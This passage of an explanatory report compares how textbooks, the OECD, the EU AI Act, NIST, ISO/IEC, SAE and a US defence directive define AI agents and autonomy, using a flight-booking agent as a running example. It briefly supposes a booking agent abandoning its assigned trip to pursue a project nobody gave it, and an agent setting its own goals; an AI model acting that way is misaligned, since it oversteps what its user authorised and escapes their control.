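# How laws, standards and AI developers define AI agents and autonomy

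## Terms needed to compare the definitions

An AI agent, in the loosest common use, is an artificial intelligence system that acts towards a goal with some independence from the person it works for. That independence is usually called autonomy. Neither term has a settled meaning. Computer scientists were already arguing over the meaning of "agent" in the 1990s. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have since written their own definitions for different purposes, so the same product can be an agent under one document and ordinary software under another.

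The wording of these definitions now affects people who will never read them. In November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Whether a shopper's browser extension breaks the airline's rules depends on a single defined term. Air travel is also a convenient test case because a chatbot and an agent can be given the same request.

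### One request, two systems

Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Chicago to Lisbon on Friday for under $900, and wants a new flight if the airline cancels the first one. A chatbot gives advice. It might suggest a route through Newark and explain how refunds work, and the traveller then buys the ticket on the airline's website. An AI booking agent given the same request searches live fares, pays for a ticket and moves the traveller to another flight if the airline cancels.

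Most of this already happens. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes how an agent from the company Booked AI searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight on a major international airline. The customer confirmed the flight and fare in the conversation, and the agent never received the card number.

The chatbot and the booking agent could contain the same AI model. A model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs, without the surrounding software. A language model turns text into more text. An AI system is the model plus the interface and software through which people use it. The booking agent also has tools and a scaffold. A tool is an outside function, such as a search or a payment. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model its inputs, runs the tools its outputs call for, and returns the results.

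The division of labour is strict. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation that the developer of the Claude models gives to programmers. For the Lisbon trip the cycle runs like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the traveller's request and a list of available tools, with the form that each tool's inputs must take.
2. The model outputs a tool call: a structured piece of text with the name of a tool, say the flight search, and the values to fill in, such as the airports and the date.
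3. The scaffold picks out those values and runs the search.
4. The scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far, with the search results added.
5. The model outputs another tool call, perhaps a booking this time, and the cycle repeats. If it outputs an ordinary answer instead, the loop ends.

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the tools in a simulated airline service desk on which researchers test agents. They include functions to search for direct flights, look up a flight's status, book a reservation, change its flights, cancel it and transfer the customer to a human. Some of these only read information. Booking and cancelling change external state, meaning anything outside the agent system that its actions can lastingly alter. A booking, for example, takes up a seat and moves money. A chatbot without tools can write a perfect booking request,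 but no software will carry it out.

A system that only gives advice and one that buys a ticket can differ solely in their scaffold and tools, and a definition based only on the model will miss that difference. Agent products commonly share models. Nearly all of the 30 widely used products documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The difference matters for safety because, according to the Index, a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can do the harm directly.

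But some systems are hard to place on either side of this boundary. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that Southwest Airlines launched a ChatGPT plugin in October 2026 that lets customers search for and compare flights. Customers complete the purchase on Southwest's own website. The plugin does more than give advice from memory, since it fetches live flight information, but it does not buy anything, so whether it counts as an agent depends on the definition used.

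Either the customer or Anthropic may run the loop, depending on the tool. For most tools, the customer's software runs each call, so a company that builds a travel assistant on Claude can inspect or block every step. For web search and a few other functions, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and one request may trigger several searches before the customer's software receives anything back.

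The phrase "with human approval" can describe arrangements that give quite different assurance. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the test that the simulated service desk comes from, the airline's policy tells the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit yes before making it. A model can fail to follow that instruction. In the Booked AI sale, the payment system did the checking. Mastercard tied the customer's approval to the transaction, and the payment would not have gone through if the details had not matched.

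### What computer scientists meant by an agent

The tool loop is recent, but people have argued for decades about which programs count as agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gave the broadest definition in 1995. Under that definition, a thing is an agent if people can regard it as sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on them. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in a later edition, keeps the definition almost word for word. A software agent senses by receiving keystrokes, files and network packets, and acts by displaying output, writing files and sending packets.

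Both travel systems easily pass this test, and so does a pocket calculator. Russell and Norvig acknowledge this, but add that analyzing a calculator as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. They meant the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Legislators need to make that division, which is a reason for caution when a legal text borrows textbook language.

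Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings asked for more. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, set out what they called a weak notion of agency, with four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people;
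- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards a goal and does more than respond.

They distinguished this from a stronger notion, common among AI researchers, which also requires that designers describe or build the agent in terms of mental concepts such as belief and intention. They also worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term without some discussion. The variety of products now sold as agents suggests that this worry was reasonable.

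In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser asked how an agent differs from any other program. They observed that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program perceives and acts. They therefore defined an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in a way that affects what it will sense later.

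Franklin and Graesser tested their definition on a payroll program, which fails for two reasons. Its output does not normally change what it reads next, and it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might well pass. A thermostat also passes, which Franklin and Graesser accepted in order to have a definition at all.

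Their test fits current systems well. A language model by itself resembles the payroll program because it takes in text, produces text and stops. The scaffold supplies both missing conditions by returning the result of each action to the model and keeping the process going. A booking agent that keeps checking the flight's status until departure is almost certainly an agent by this standard. The chatbot is harder to classify because its answer influences the traveller's next message, but it does nothing between messages.

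### Five senses of agency

These definitions, together with everyday usage, contain five ideas that are easy to run together:

1. Perceiving and acting. The system takes in information and does something in response. A thermostat manages this.
2. Pursuing a goal. The system selects its actions because they lead towards some outcome, such as a ticket to Lisbon for under $900. The goal may come from somebody else. By an agent's "own agenda" Franklin and Graesser explicitly included goals that a designer had built in.
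3. Acting for someone else. The system stands in for a person who has given it permission, as a human travel agent does.
4. Operating unsupervised. The system carries on without a person directing or approving each step.
5. Setting one's own goals. The system itself determines what to aim at. A booking agent that dropped the Lisbon trip and started on some project nobody had given it would be an agent in this sense.

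Unlike the other terms, "acting for someone else" describes a relationship rather than a mechanism. Franklin and Graesser noted that "agent" in ordinary English can mean one who acts or one who acts in another's place with permission, and they based their definition on the first meaning. A simple script that buys a concert ticket at nine in the morning on its owner's instructions acts for someone else. Few people would call the script intelligent, but it could still spend the owner's money on a ticket for the wrong night.

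The other senses don't always go together in practice either. Wooldridge and Jennings open their survey with several imagined scenes. In one, a digital assistant notices that a conference has accepted its user's paper and, without prompting, looks into travel arrangements and presents the cheapest and most convenient options. This 1995 assistant shows more initiative than Booked AI's agent, which started from a customer's request. It also has less effect on the world, since it only summarizes the options and buys nothing. A single scale from "less agentic" to "more agentic" would have to rank one above the other, and it isn't obvious which should rank higher.

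"Autonomy" also has more than one meaning. Wooldridge and Jennings use it for operating without direct intervention. Staufer and colleagues likewise mean only automation without a human in the loop, and they expressly exclude independent volition. The *Intelligent Agents* chapter instead says that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. Its example is a dung beetle that, after someone has taken away its ball of dung, still mimes plugging the nest with it. By this definition, the unsupervised beetle has little autonomy, while a system that learns quickly under constant supervision could have a lot. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose definition of AI many governments draw on, treats autonomy and agency as separate concepts.

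### Four jobs for a definition

Disagreement over what a term means matters more because people use definitions for different purposes. They use them to set the scope of a law or other set of rules, to trigger a duty, to describe a product, or to place a system on a scale.

United's new terms are a private contract, not a law, but they clearly show how a definition's scope can be set. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the terms define an "Automated Agent" as any program, service or built-in feature, wholly or partly autonomous, that uses United's website or app to run searches, make or manage bookings and purchases, or copy data. It still counts as one if a person supervises it or approves what it does. The terms exempt search engines that index public pages, assistive technology and ordinary browsers operated by people.

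The same definition triggers a duty to get United's prior written permission before using an Automated Agent on the site or app. A drafter could separate the definition from the duty, for instance by defining the term to cover every automated tool but requiring permission only for tools that can make payments. United requires permission for every tool the definition covers, which makes the rule very broad. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, points out that the wording could also affect award search tools, which look for seats that travellers can buy with miles.

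Whether the ban is too broad depends on the reason for it. CBS News reports that United cited exposed login details, unintended purchases and check-in rules that require passengers to confirm personally that their bags hold nothing prohibited. A tool that only looks up fares without logging in raises none of these problems. But banning such a tool makes sense if United also wants to limit automated searches. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United undoubtedly wants to avoid a surge of them from bots.

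A product description has to be useful to people who build things. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools. This helps developers decide what to build, because workflows are more predictable and agents more flexible. The distinction would suit United poorly, because a ban on "agents" in Anthropic's sense would not cover a booking bot with a fixed sequence of steps, even though the bot would make the same purchase with the same stored credit card as an agent would. United's definition would not help developers either, since it puts a data scraper and a travel assistant in one category.

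Scales of autonomy also pose a problem, because someone usually turns them into a cut-off. To decide which products belonged in their index, Staufer and colleagues borrowed a scale based on the user's role, which runs from operator to observer. They included only systems at or above the level where the user and agent plan and carry out the work together. They also required write access to a computer, at least three autonomous tool calls and the ability to handle more than one narrow kind of task, and they excluded products confined to a single field. These criteria are sensible for a survey of the most influential general-purpose agents. They would be a poor way to set the scope of a consumer protection law, because they would probably exclude an agent that only buys plane tickets.

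The definitions give different results for Booked AI's sale. If the airline had been United, the agent would have needed permission, because United's rules apply even when the customer approves the booking and, as Travel Noire notes, when it is made through a travel agency. Under Anthropic's distinction, the classification depends on whether the model or a programmer determined the order of the steps, which the customer cannot see. The index would most likely exclude the product as too specialised. None of these tests covers the check that tied the payment to the approved flight and amount, although that check is a safety-relevant property, meaning a feature that changes how likely or how severe harm is.

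## Autonomy as a degree of independence in the OECD, EU and NIST definitions

Governments have mostly defined AI systems rather than AI agents, and their definitions list autonomy as one feature among several. Autonomy here means the degree to which a system operates without human involvement. The most influential wording comes from the OECD, which first adopted it in 2019. The European Union put a revised version into its AI Act, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the original for its guidance on managing AI risks. The texts look nearly identical, but only the EU's makes autonomy a condition for counting as an AI system.

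### From a general remark to a legal condition

OECD countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it the following month. It originally defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". A second sentence added that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". That sentence described AI systems in general and set no minimum level of autonomy, so nobody could use it to show that a particular program fell outside the definition.

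The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, partly to take account of generative AI. It gave its reasons in a post on its website, with a disclaimer that the post need not reflect its official views. In the new second sentence, AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The drafters dropped "operate with varying levels" because readers might think it meant that a single system's autonomy changes over time. They added adaptiveness because some systems, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user's voice, keep changing after release.

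The OECD also deleted "human-defined" before "objectives", explaining that objectives can be implicit and that some systems can learn new ones. A language model like ChatGPT, for example, acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback, rather than through explicit programming. The definition no longer assumes that a person set the system's objectives, which matters to anyone who thinks of autonomy as setting one's own goals. But the OECD made this change in the wording about objectives and kept autonomy separate, as a matter of degree.

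An explanatory memorandum published in March 2024 clarified the definition without rewording it. According to the OECD (2024), the definition is meant to set out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the Recommendation. EU officials later cited the memorandum when they divided a system's life into a building phase and a use phase.

The OECD revised its text expecting the EU to use it, according to Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*. Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows the 2023 version closely but merges its two sentences into one. An AI system must now be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and meet several other conditions.

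The merger turned a general statement about AI systems into a condition that each system must meet. It also brought back the phrase that the OECD had just removed as misleading. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reads the phrase as requiring only that a system have some independence. Taken literally, the phrase would now describe a product with several autonomy settings, such as a booking agent that a traveller can set either to ask before each payment or to pay without asking.

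### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, the month the definition began to apply. According to *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a summary from that April by the law firm Orrick, the Commission had approved the guidelines but not yet formally adopted them. The adopted text is dated 29 July. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

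In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), Article 3(1) has seven elements:

1. "Machine-based". The system runs on hardware and software. Quantum computers count, and so do biological systems if they can compute.
2. "Varying levels of autonomy". The system has at least some independence from people.
3. "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Some systems go on learning while people use them. Because of the word "may", a system does not have to.
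4. "Explicit or implicit objectives". Developers can code a goal directly, or an observer may have to deduce it from the system's behaviour.
5. "Infers". The system works out from its input how to generate outputs. This separates AI from software that only executes rules written by people.
6. "Predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". These are the main kinds of output. A recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically.
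7. "Can influence physical or virtual environments". The output might move a robot arm, or it might affect data or other software.

The fourth element, a system's objectives, is easy to confuse with its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. (Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and then supplies it.) In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department do its work. The distinction matters because the Act bases many of its duties on intended purpose.

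The chatbot and the booking agent that were both asked for a flight to Lisbon meet all seven elements. They differ most clearly in their outputs, since the chatbot recommends a flight and the agent decides on one and buys it. But the Act lists the kinds of output as alternatives, so a recommendation is enough. The Act also requires only that the output can influence an environment, and a recommendation can influence what a traveller does.

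A system doesn't need to have every element throughout its life. For example, a model that learned from data only during development still qualifies.

### How little independence is enough

Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to run without human intervention. The European Commission describes a range from systems in which a person performs every task through manual controls to systems that need no human involvement. Only the fully manual end of this range falls outside the definition.

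A system can meet the autonomy requirement even if it does nothing until a person gives it input. It only has to produce an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified. One of the Commission's examples is an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from knowledge that human specialists have encoded. It qualifies because it produces a recommendation itself, even though a person supplies the facts. The chatbot that suggests flying through Newark qualifies for the same reason, even if the traveller considers its suggestion carefully before acting.

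This requirement is very easy to meet. Read literally, it might cover the pocket calculator that Russell and Norvig discussed in their textbook, since the person pressing the keys does not specify the answer. The separate requirement of inference excludes the calculator.

The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because the capacity to infer outputs is key to a system's autonomy. If so, it's hard to imagine a system that infers but has no autonomy. The Commission's guidelines contain no concrete example of one, and every excluded product they describe appears under the heading of inference.

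Adaptiveness is different from autonomy, although people often discuss the two together. A shopping site's recommender that learns from each customer, while staff check every suggestion, is adaptive but not very autonomous. A booking agent could run for months without supervision even if its model never changes. To count as an AI system under Article 3(1), either product would need some autonomy but would not have to be adaptive.

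### What the inference test excludes

Inference settles most borderline cases, so its meaning has more practical effect than the meaning of autonomy. The OECD and the EU use the same words for it but explain them differently. For the OECD, a running system infers how to generate outputs when it passes an input through a model to compute an output, as an image classifier does with the pixels of a photograph. The European Commission also calls that process inference, but it applies the phrase "infers, how to generate outputs" to the building phase, and so to the techniques developers used to build the system.

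Two kinds of technique qualify. In machine learning, a system learns from data. A spam filter, for instance, learns patterns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, then uses those patterns to classify new messages. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, a system reasons from facts and rules that people have encoded, as early expert systems for medical diagnosis did.

The Commission places four kinds of software outside the definition:

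- programs that speed up or approximate established mathematical methods, including some that use machine learning to allocate a satellite's bandwidth;
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or showing sales figures on a dashboard;
- classical heuristics, which find approximate solutions by rules of thumb or trial and error;
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

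These exclusions have little to do with supervision. The satellite software predicts network traffic and distributes power and bandwidth accordingly, presumably without anyone approving each change. The definition still excludes it, but covers a chatbot that somebody watches constantly. The script that buys its owner a concert ticket spends money unsupervised, but Recital 12 excludes it because it only carries out a rule that a person wrote.

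The Commission's example of a classical heuristic, a chess program that uses a method called minimax, lies close to the boundary. Before each move, the program searches through its own possible moves and the opponent's possible replies. It scores the resulting positions with a formula that its programmers wrote, which might count a queen as nine points and a knight as three. It then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program.

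Suppose the program could capture a knight, but the opponent could then capture its queen. This would gain three points and lose nine. A quiet move elsewhere loses nothing, whatever the opponent does, so the program plays that instead. The program runs on a machine, has an objective, and outputs a decision that changes the position on a virtual board. It also appears to have enough autonomy by the standard the Commission applies to the expert system, because a person enters the opponent's last move and the program produces a reply that nobody specified.

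The Commission nonetheless excludes the program on the grounds that such programs apply predefined rules, can assess positions without first learning from data, and may lack the adaptability of systems that learn from experience. These grounds are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission counts the medical expert system as AI although it does not learn from data either, and adaptiveness is optional for every other system. The guidelines also include searching among the operations by which logic-based AI systems reason, and minimax is a search method. The program would be even harder to exclude under the OECD's account of inference, because it computes an output by running its input through an algorithm.

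The exclusion is defensible on practical grounds, since minimax chess programs are decades old and treating them as a new kind of technology would help nobody. When discussing optimisation software, the Commission suggests that many years of established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. That is a sensible way to keep old software out of a new law, but it relies on familiarity rather than independence. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically, so a company whose product is close to the boundary can't rely on the list of examples alone.

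### The older wording in US federal documents

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations in any sector that build or use AI. It uses the OECD's 2019 wording with small changes, describing an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs for a given set of objectives and repeating the OECD's sentence about varying levels of autonomy. It leaves out "human-defined" before "objectives", a change the OECD also made ten months later.

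NIST credits two sources for the definition, the OECD's Recommendation and the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. The two use "autonomy" differently. The ISO standard applies the word only to systems that can change their own goal or domain of use without outside control. This difference matters less in a voluntary framework than it would in a law that applied only to autonomous systems, because no company has to prove that its product falls outside the framework's definition.

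NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page, but has not yet replaced this version. It had planned a formal review by 2028. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave it more specific instructions, which NIST says include removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's summary of those instructions does not mention the definition. But NIST has promised to keep the framework aligned with international standards, which would be a reason to adopt the OECD's newer wording.

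Other NIST documents don't always use the framework's definition. In December 2025, NIST released preliminary draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft doesn't define "AI" and treats any system that uses AI capabilities as an AI system.

When Congress adapted the OECD's original definition of AI for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, it borrowed the first sentence, including "human-defined objectives", but left out the second, which covers autonomy. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order gives SI the meaning that AI already has in the 2020 statute. The new name therefore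 does not imply that a system is more capable or more independent.

Agencies have begun to change their vocabulary. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its existing name. The federal definition could change too. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new one, though only Congress can amend the statute.

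The table compares the wording that bears on autonomy in each text.

| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy | Adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | General remark that AI systems operate with varying levels | Absent |
| US statute, 2020 | "Human-defined" | Absent | Absent |
| NIST, 2023 | "A given set of objectives" | Same remark as the OECD's in 2019 | Absent |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | General remark that systems vary in their levels | Part of the same remark |
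| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Condition that each system must meet | Optional |

### Why the threshold is so low

A broad definition is useful to legislators partly because its autonomy condition does not depend on any particular technology. According to the European Commission, the condition concerns a system's ability to interact with its surroundings, whatever technique or model architecture the developers chose. The OECD's 2019 phrase therefore applies without amendment to booking agents that appeared years later. The inference condition is less neutral about technology because it refers to particular families of technique.

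The OECD also argues that shared terms let countries cooperate even when they regulate AI differently, and it revised its definition partly to align it with policy in the EU and Japan. The agreement is only partial, because the definitions differ on inference and the 2020 US statute does not mention autonomy. Still, a company that sells the same product in the EU and the US can start from much the same description of it.

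The most important argument for the EU's approach is that the Act addresses risk in provisions other than the definition. Meeting the definition does not by itself create any obligations. The Act bans certain practices, regulates high-risk systems and sets transparency requirements for a limited number of systems. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to fall into none of these groups. Whether a system does depends largely on its intended use. For example, the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so a tool that ranks job applicants for a manager to review may be subject to stricter requirements than an agent that buys plane tickets unsupervised.

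If both products have "some degree" of autonomy, and so does a spam filter, the term does little to distinguish one system from another. Congress left autonomy out of the 2020 US statute, but it is difficult to name a system the statute covers that an autonomy requirement would have excluded. A traveller who learns that a booking product meets the EU's autonomy condition still doesn't know whether it can spend money, or whether anyone will see a payment before it goes through.

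Defenders of the definition can reply that its drafters wanted to set the scope of a law or a set of principles, not to rank systems by danger. The OECD described the goal this way in 2024, and the reply is persuasive as an account of scope. A higher threshold would also be easy to evade. If the Act covered only systems that ran without human approval, a company could add a confirmation button that customers press without reading and claim that its product was no longer AI. Under the existing definition, adding the button does not change whether the Act applies.

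The reply works less well for the word "levels", which suggests that autonomy can be measured. The European Commission calls the level of autonomy an important consideration for providers designing human oversight, because systems that run with little or no human intervention may create additional risks in high-risk areas. But its guidelines describe only the two ends of the range and offer no way to tell where a product lies between them. The provider of the recruitment tool must work out for itself whether a manager who approves 200 rankings an hour is closely involved in the decisions or hardly involved.

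## Narrower meanings of autonomy in technical standards and military policy

*Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital technology, argues that autonomy requires more than acting without human control. It gives the examples of fire alarms and airbags, which act without human control but which few people would call autonomous. Several standards bodies and the US Defense Department also use the word more narrowly than EU law does, or avoid it altogether, and they disagree about what else autonomy requires.

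### The self-direction test in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989 is the AI vocabulary of two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Three entries in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) matter here:

- An AI agent is an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals".
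- Automation means that a process or system works without human intervention "under specified conditions".
- Autonomy means that a system can change its goal or its intended domain of use "without external intervention, control or oversight".

So an AI agent is automated by definition, but it need not be autonomous. The standard also has a word for the opposite of autonomy, "heteronomy", which describes a system that operates under outside intervention, control or oversight. Clause 5.13 arranges all of this on one scale:

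| Category | Step | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Heteronomous | No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| Heteronomous | Assistance | The system assists an operator |
| Heteronomous | Partial automation | Some sub-functions run automatically, but an outside agent keeps control |
| Heteronomous | Conditional automation | The system does a specific job continuously, and an outside agent stands ready to take over |
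| Heteronomous | High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| Heteronomous | Full automation | The system can perform its entire mission without outside intervention |
| Autonomous | Autonomy | The system can change its goals or operating domain without outside intervention, control or oversight |

The first six steps of the scale measure how much of a job the machine does, while the seventh and last concerns who decides what the job is. Better engineering could take a booking agent from assistance to full automation without bringing it any closer to choosing its own goals. The scale also has no obvious place for a program that picks its own projects but needs constant help to finish them.

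The 2022 text is still the published edition, although amendments are in progress. A draft on generative AI, listed in one catalogue under its German title, ISO/IEC's *Konzepte und Terminologie der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), went to a vote between August and November 2025. It adds terms such as "foundation model" and "prompt" but does not change the three entries or the scale. The responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), set a target publication date of 26 October 2026.

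The standard does not define "goal", which makes the test hard to apply. Suppose the airline cancels the flight to Lisbon, and the booking agent stops monitoring that flight and starts looking for another. It has changed its immediate goal without asking anyone. If changing an immediate goal is enough, a lot of ordinary planning software is autonomous, but if only the final goal counts, probably no travel product on sale qualifies, because the traveller still chose Lisbon. *Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper on how to design such systems, takes a position in between. It treats autonomy as including the ability to choose, from possible goals, those that suit the situation.

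bidt objects that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others under which people set the goals in advance, and asks how a system's "own" goal would relate to the reason people built it. That is a fair criticism of the wording. But there is a good case for keeping a separate word for a system that replaces the goal it was given, since many people fear exactly this when they hear that a machine is autonomous. The cost is that the word then describes almost nothing that anyone can buy.

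### Why EU law and ISO/IEC disagree about the same product

In a note to its definition of an AI system, ISO/IEC repeats the OECD's 2019 sentence about varying levels of autonomy almost word for word, but replaces "autonomy" with "automation".

The booking agent has some independence from human involvement, which is all the autonomy that Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act requires. Under the ISO/IEC test it is only automated, because the traveller chose the destination and the company chose what the product is for. The two results are compatible because they concern different properties, so a company that correctly describes its product as "not autonomous" in ISO/IEC terms could not use that description to avoid the Act.

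*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on general-purpose AI, groups the ISO/IEC definition with those that treat autonomy as the absence of human oversight. But the ISO/IEC definition also requires that a system be able to change its goal or domain, so a system without that ability doesn't meet the definition even if nobody oversees it.

Standards bodies are inconsistent too. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) follows the vocabulary in its title. ISO's final draft *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)* uses "automation" in its title but defines six "autonomous levels" by how people and machines divide the work. BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines autonomy in its aviation vocabulary as a scale of human oversight and control. Buyers therefore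 can't assume that "autonomous" has the ISO/IEC meaning in a specification, even one that ISO published.

### SAE's driving levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its J3016 standard in 2014, and the latest edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels:

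- Level 0: the driver does all of the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls speed.
- Level 2: the system does both, and the driver supervises constantly.
- Level 3: the system does all of the driving under limited conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- Level 4: the system does all of the driving under limited conditions and nobody has to be ready. If something fails, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself.
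- Level 5: as Level 4, but wherever and whenever a typical human driver could reasonably drive.

The operational design domain is the limited set of conditions in which engineers designed a system to work. These can include particular roads, weather, speeds and times of day. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020), which adapts the idea to legal software, explains that a system can then earn a given level without having to work everywhere. This lets engineers automate the easier parts of a field first.

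The levels describe how designers divide driving between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. A Level 4 shuttle that drives slowly around a car park is therefore rated higher than a Level 2 car that can handle motorways across a continent. Levels also apply to features rather than whole vehicles, so the same car can operate at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 1 an hour later.

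"Driving" also has a restricted meaning. According to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, the standard's "dynamic driving task" covers real-time operational and tactical functions but excludes strategic ones, such as choosing the destination. Even a Level 5 car goes where somebody sends it, so by the ISO/IEC test it would be fully automated but not autonomous.

SAE avoids the term "autonomous" for several reasons. Roboticists long used it for systems that could make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but people gradually came to use it to mean little more than "automated". Some now apply it only to Level 5, while others apply it to Levels 3 through 5. The word also doesn't show whether a vehicle depends on outside communication, and SAE prefers to call vehicles that do "cooperative". In law, autonomy means self-governance, whereas a driving system follows algorithms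 and its users' commands.

The point about outside communication is easy to overlook in software. A typical booking agent may need no human help all day, but it is not self-sufficient, because it relies on a model running in somebody else's data centre and on fare data from other companies.

### Three ratings instead of one

NIST took a different route with its framework for robots and drones. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, presented the work of a group of specialists who rated a system on three axes:

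1. Mission complexity: how many subtasks the job has, how much coordination it needs, and how much the system must know.
2. Environmental complexity: how difficult the surroundings are, including terrain, moving objects, weather and obstacles to communication.
3. Human independence: how little of an operator's time, attention and skill the system needs.

The framework's term for the combined result is "contextual autonomous capability". The capability is contextual because a robot that needs no help in an empty warehouse might need a great deal on a building site.

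ALFUS's definition of autonomy, as quoted by bidt, refers to goals "assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system, so it does not require self-direction. *Platform Autonomy*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, reports that NIST similarly calls a system fully autonomous if it accomplishes its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention while adapting to conditions. ISO/IEC would call the same system fully automated and heteronomous.

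Rating the axes separately takes more work than assigning a single level. Evaluators have to decide what makes one mission more complex than another, and they could reasonably disagree about how to weigh coordination and knowledge. But separate ratings prevent a system from earning a high overall rating just for performing an easy task without supervision.

### One function in Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

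The directive classifies a weapon by whether it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that takes off, crosses an ocean and avoids storms by itself is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for an operator to choose each target. A homing missile that steers itself for its whole flight is semi-autonomous if the operator chose what it would hit. A ship's defensive gun that picks out incoming missiles and fires at them is autonomous even if a sailor is watching and can switch it off. However, the directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons of this kind from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

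Military writers also use "autonomy" more broadly. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) cites several works in which the department treats autonomy as carrying out a pre-planned mission and reacting to uncertainty without external control. The ocean-crossing drone would probably be autonomous in this sense. JAPCC complains that the public wrongly equates autonomy with decisions to use lethal force. That complaint is reasonable about drones in general, but navigation is mostly irrelevant to the directive's narrower purpose of ensuring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

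The directive expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not apply to a software agent that chose which computers to attack, even though the agent would fit the pattern of the definition.

### A driverless taxi in a mapped district

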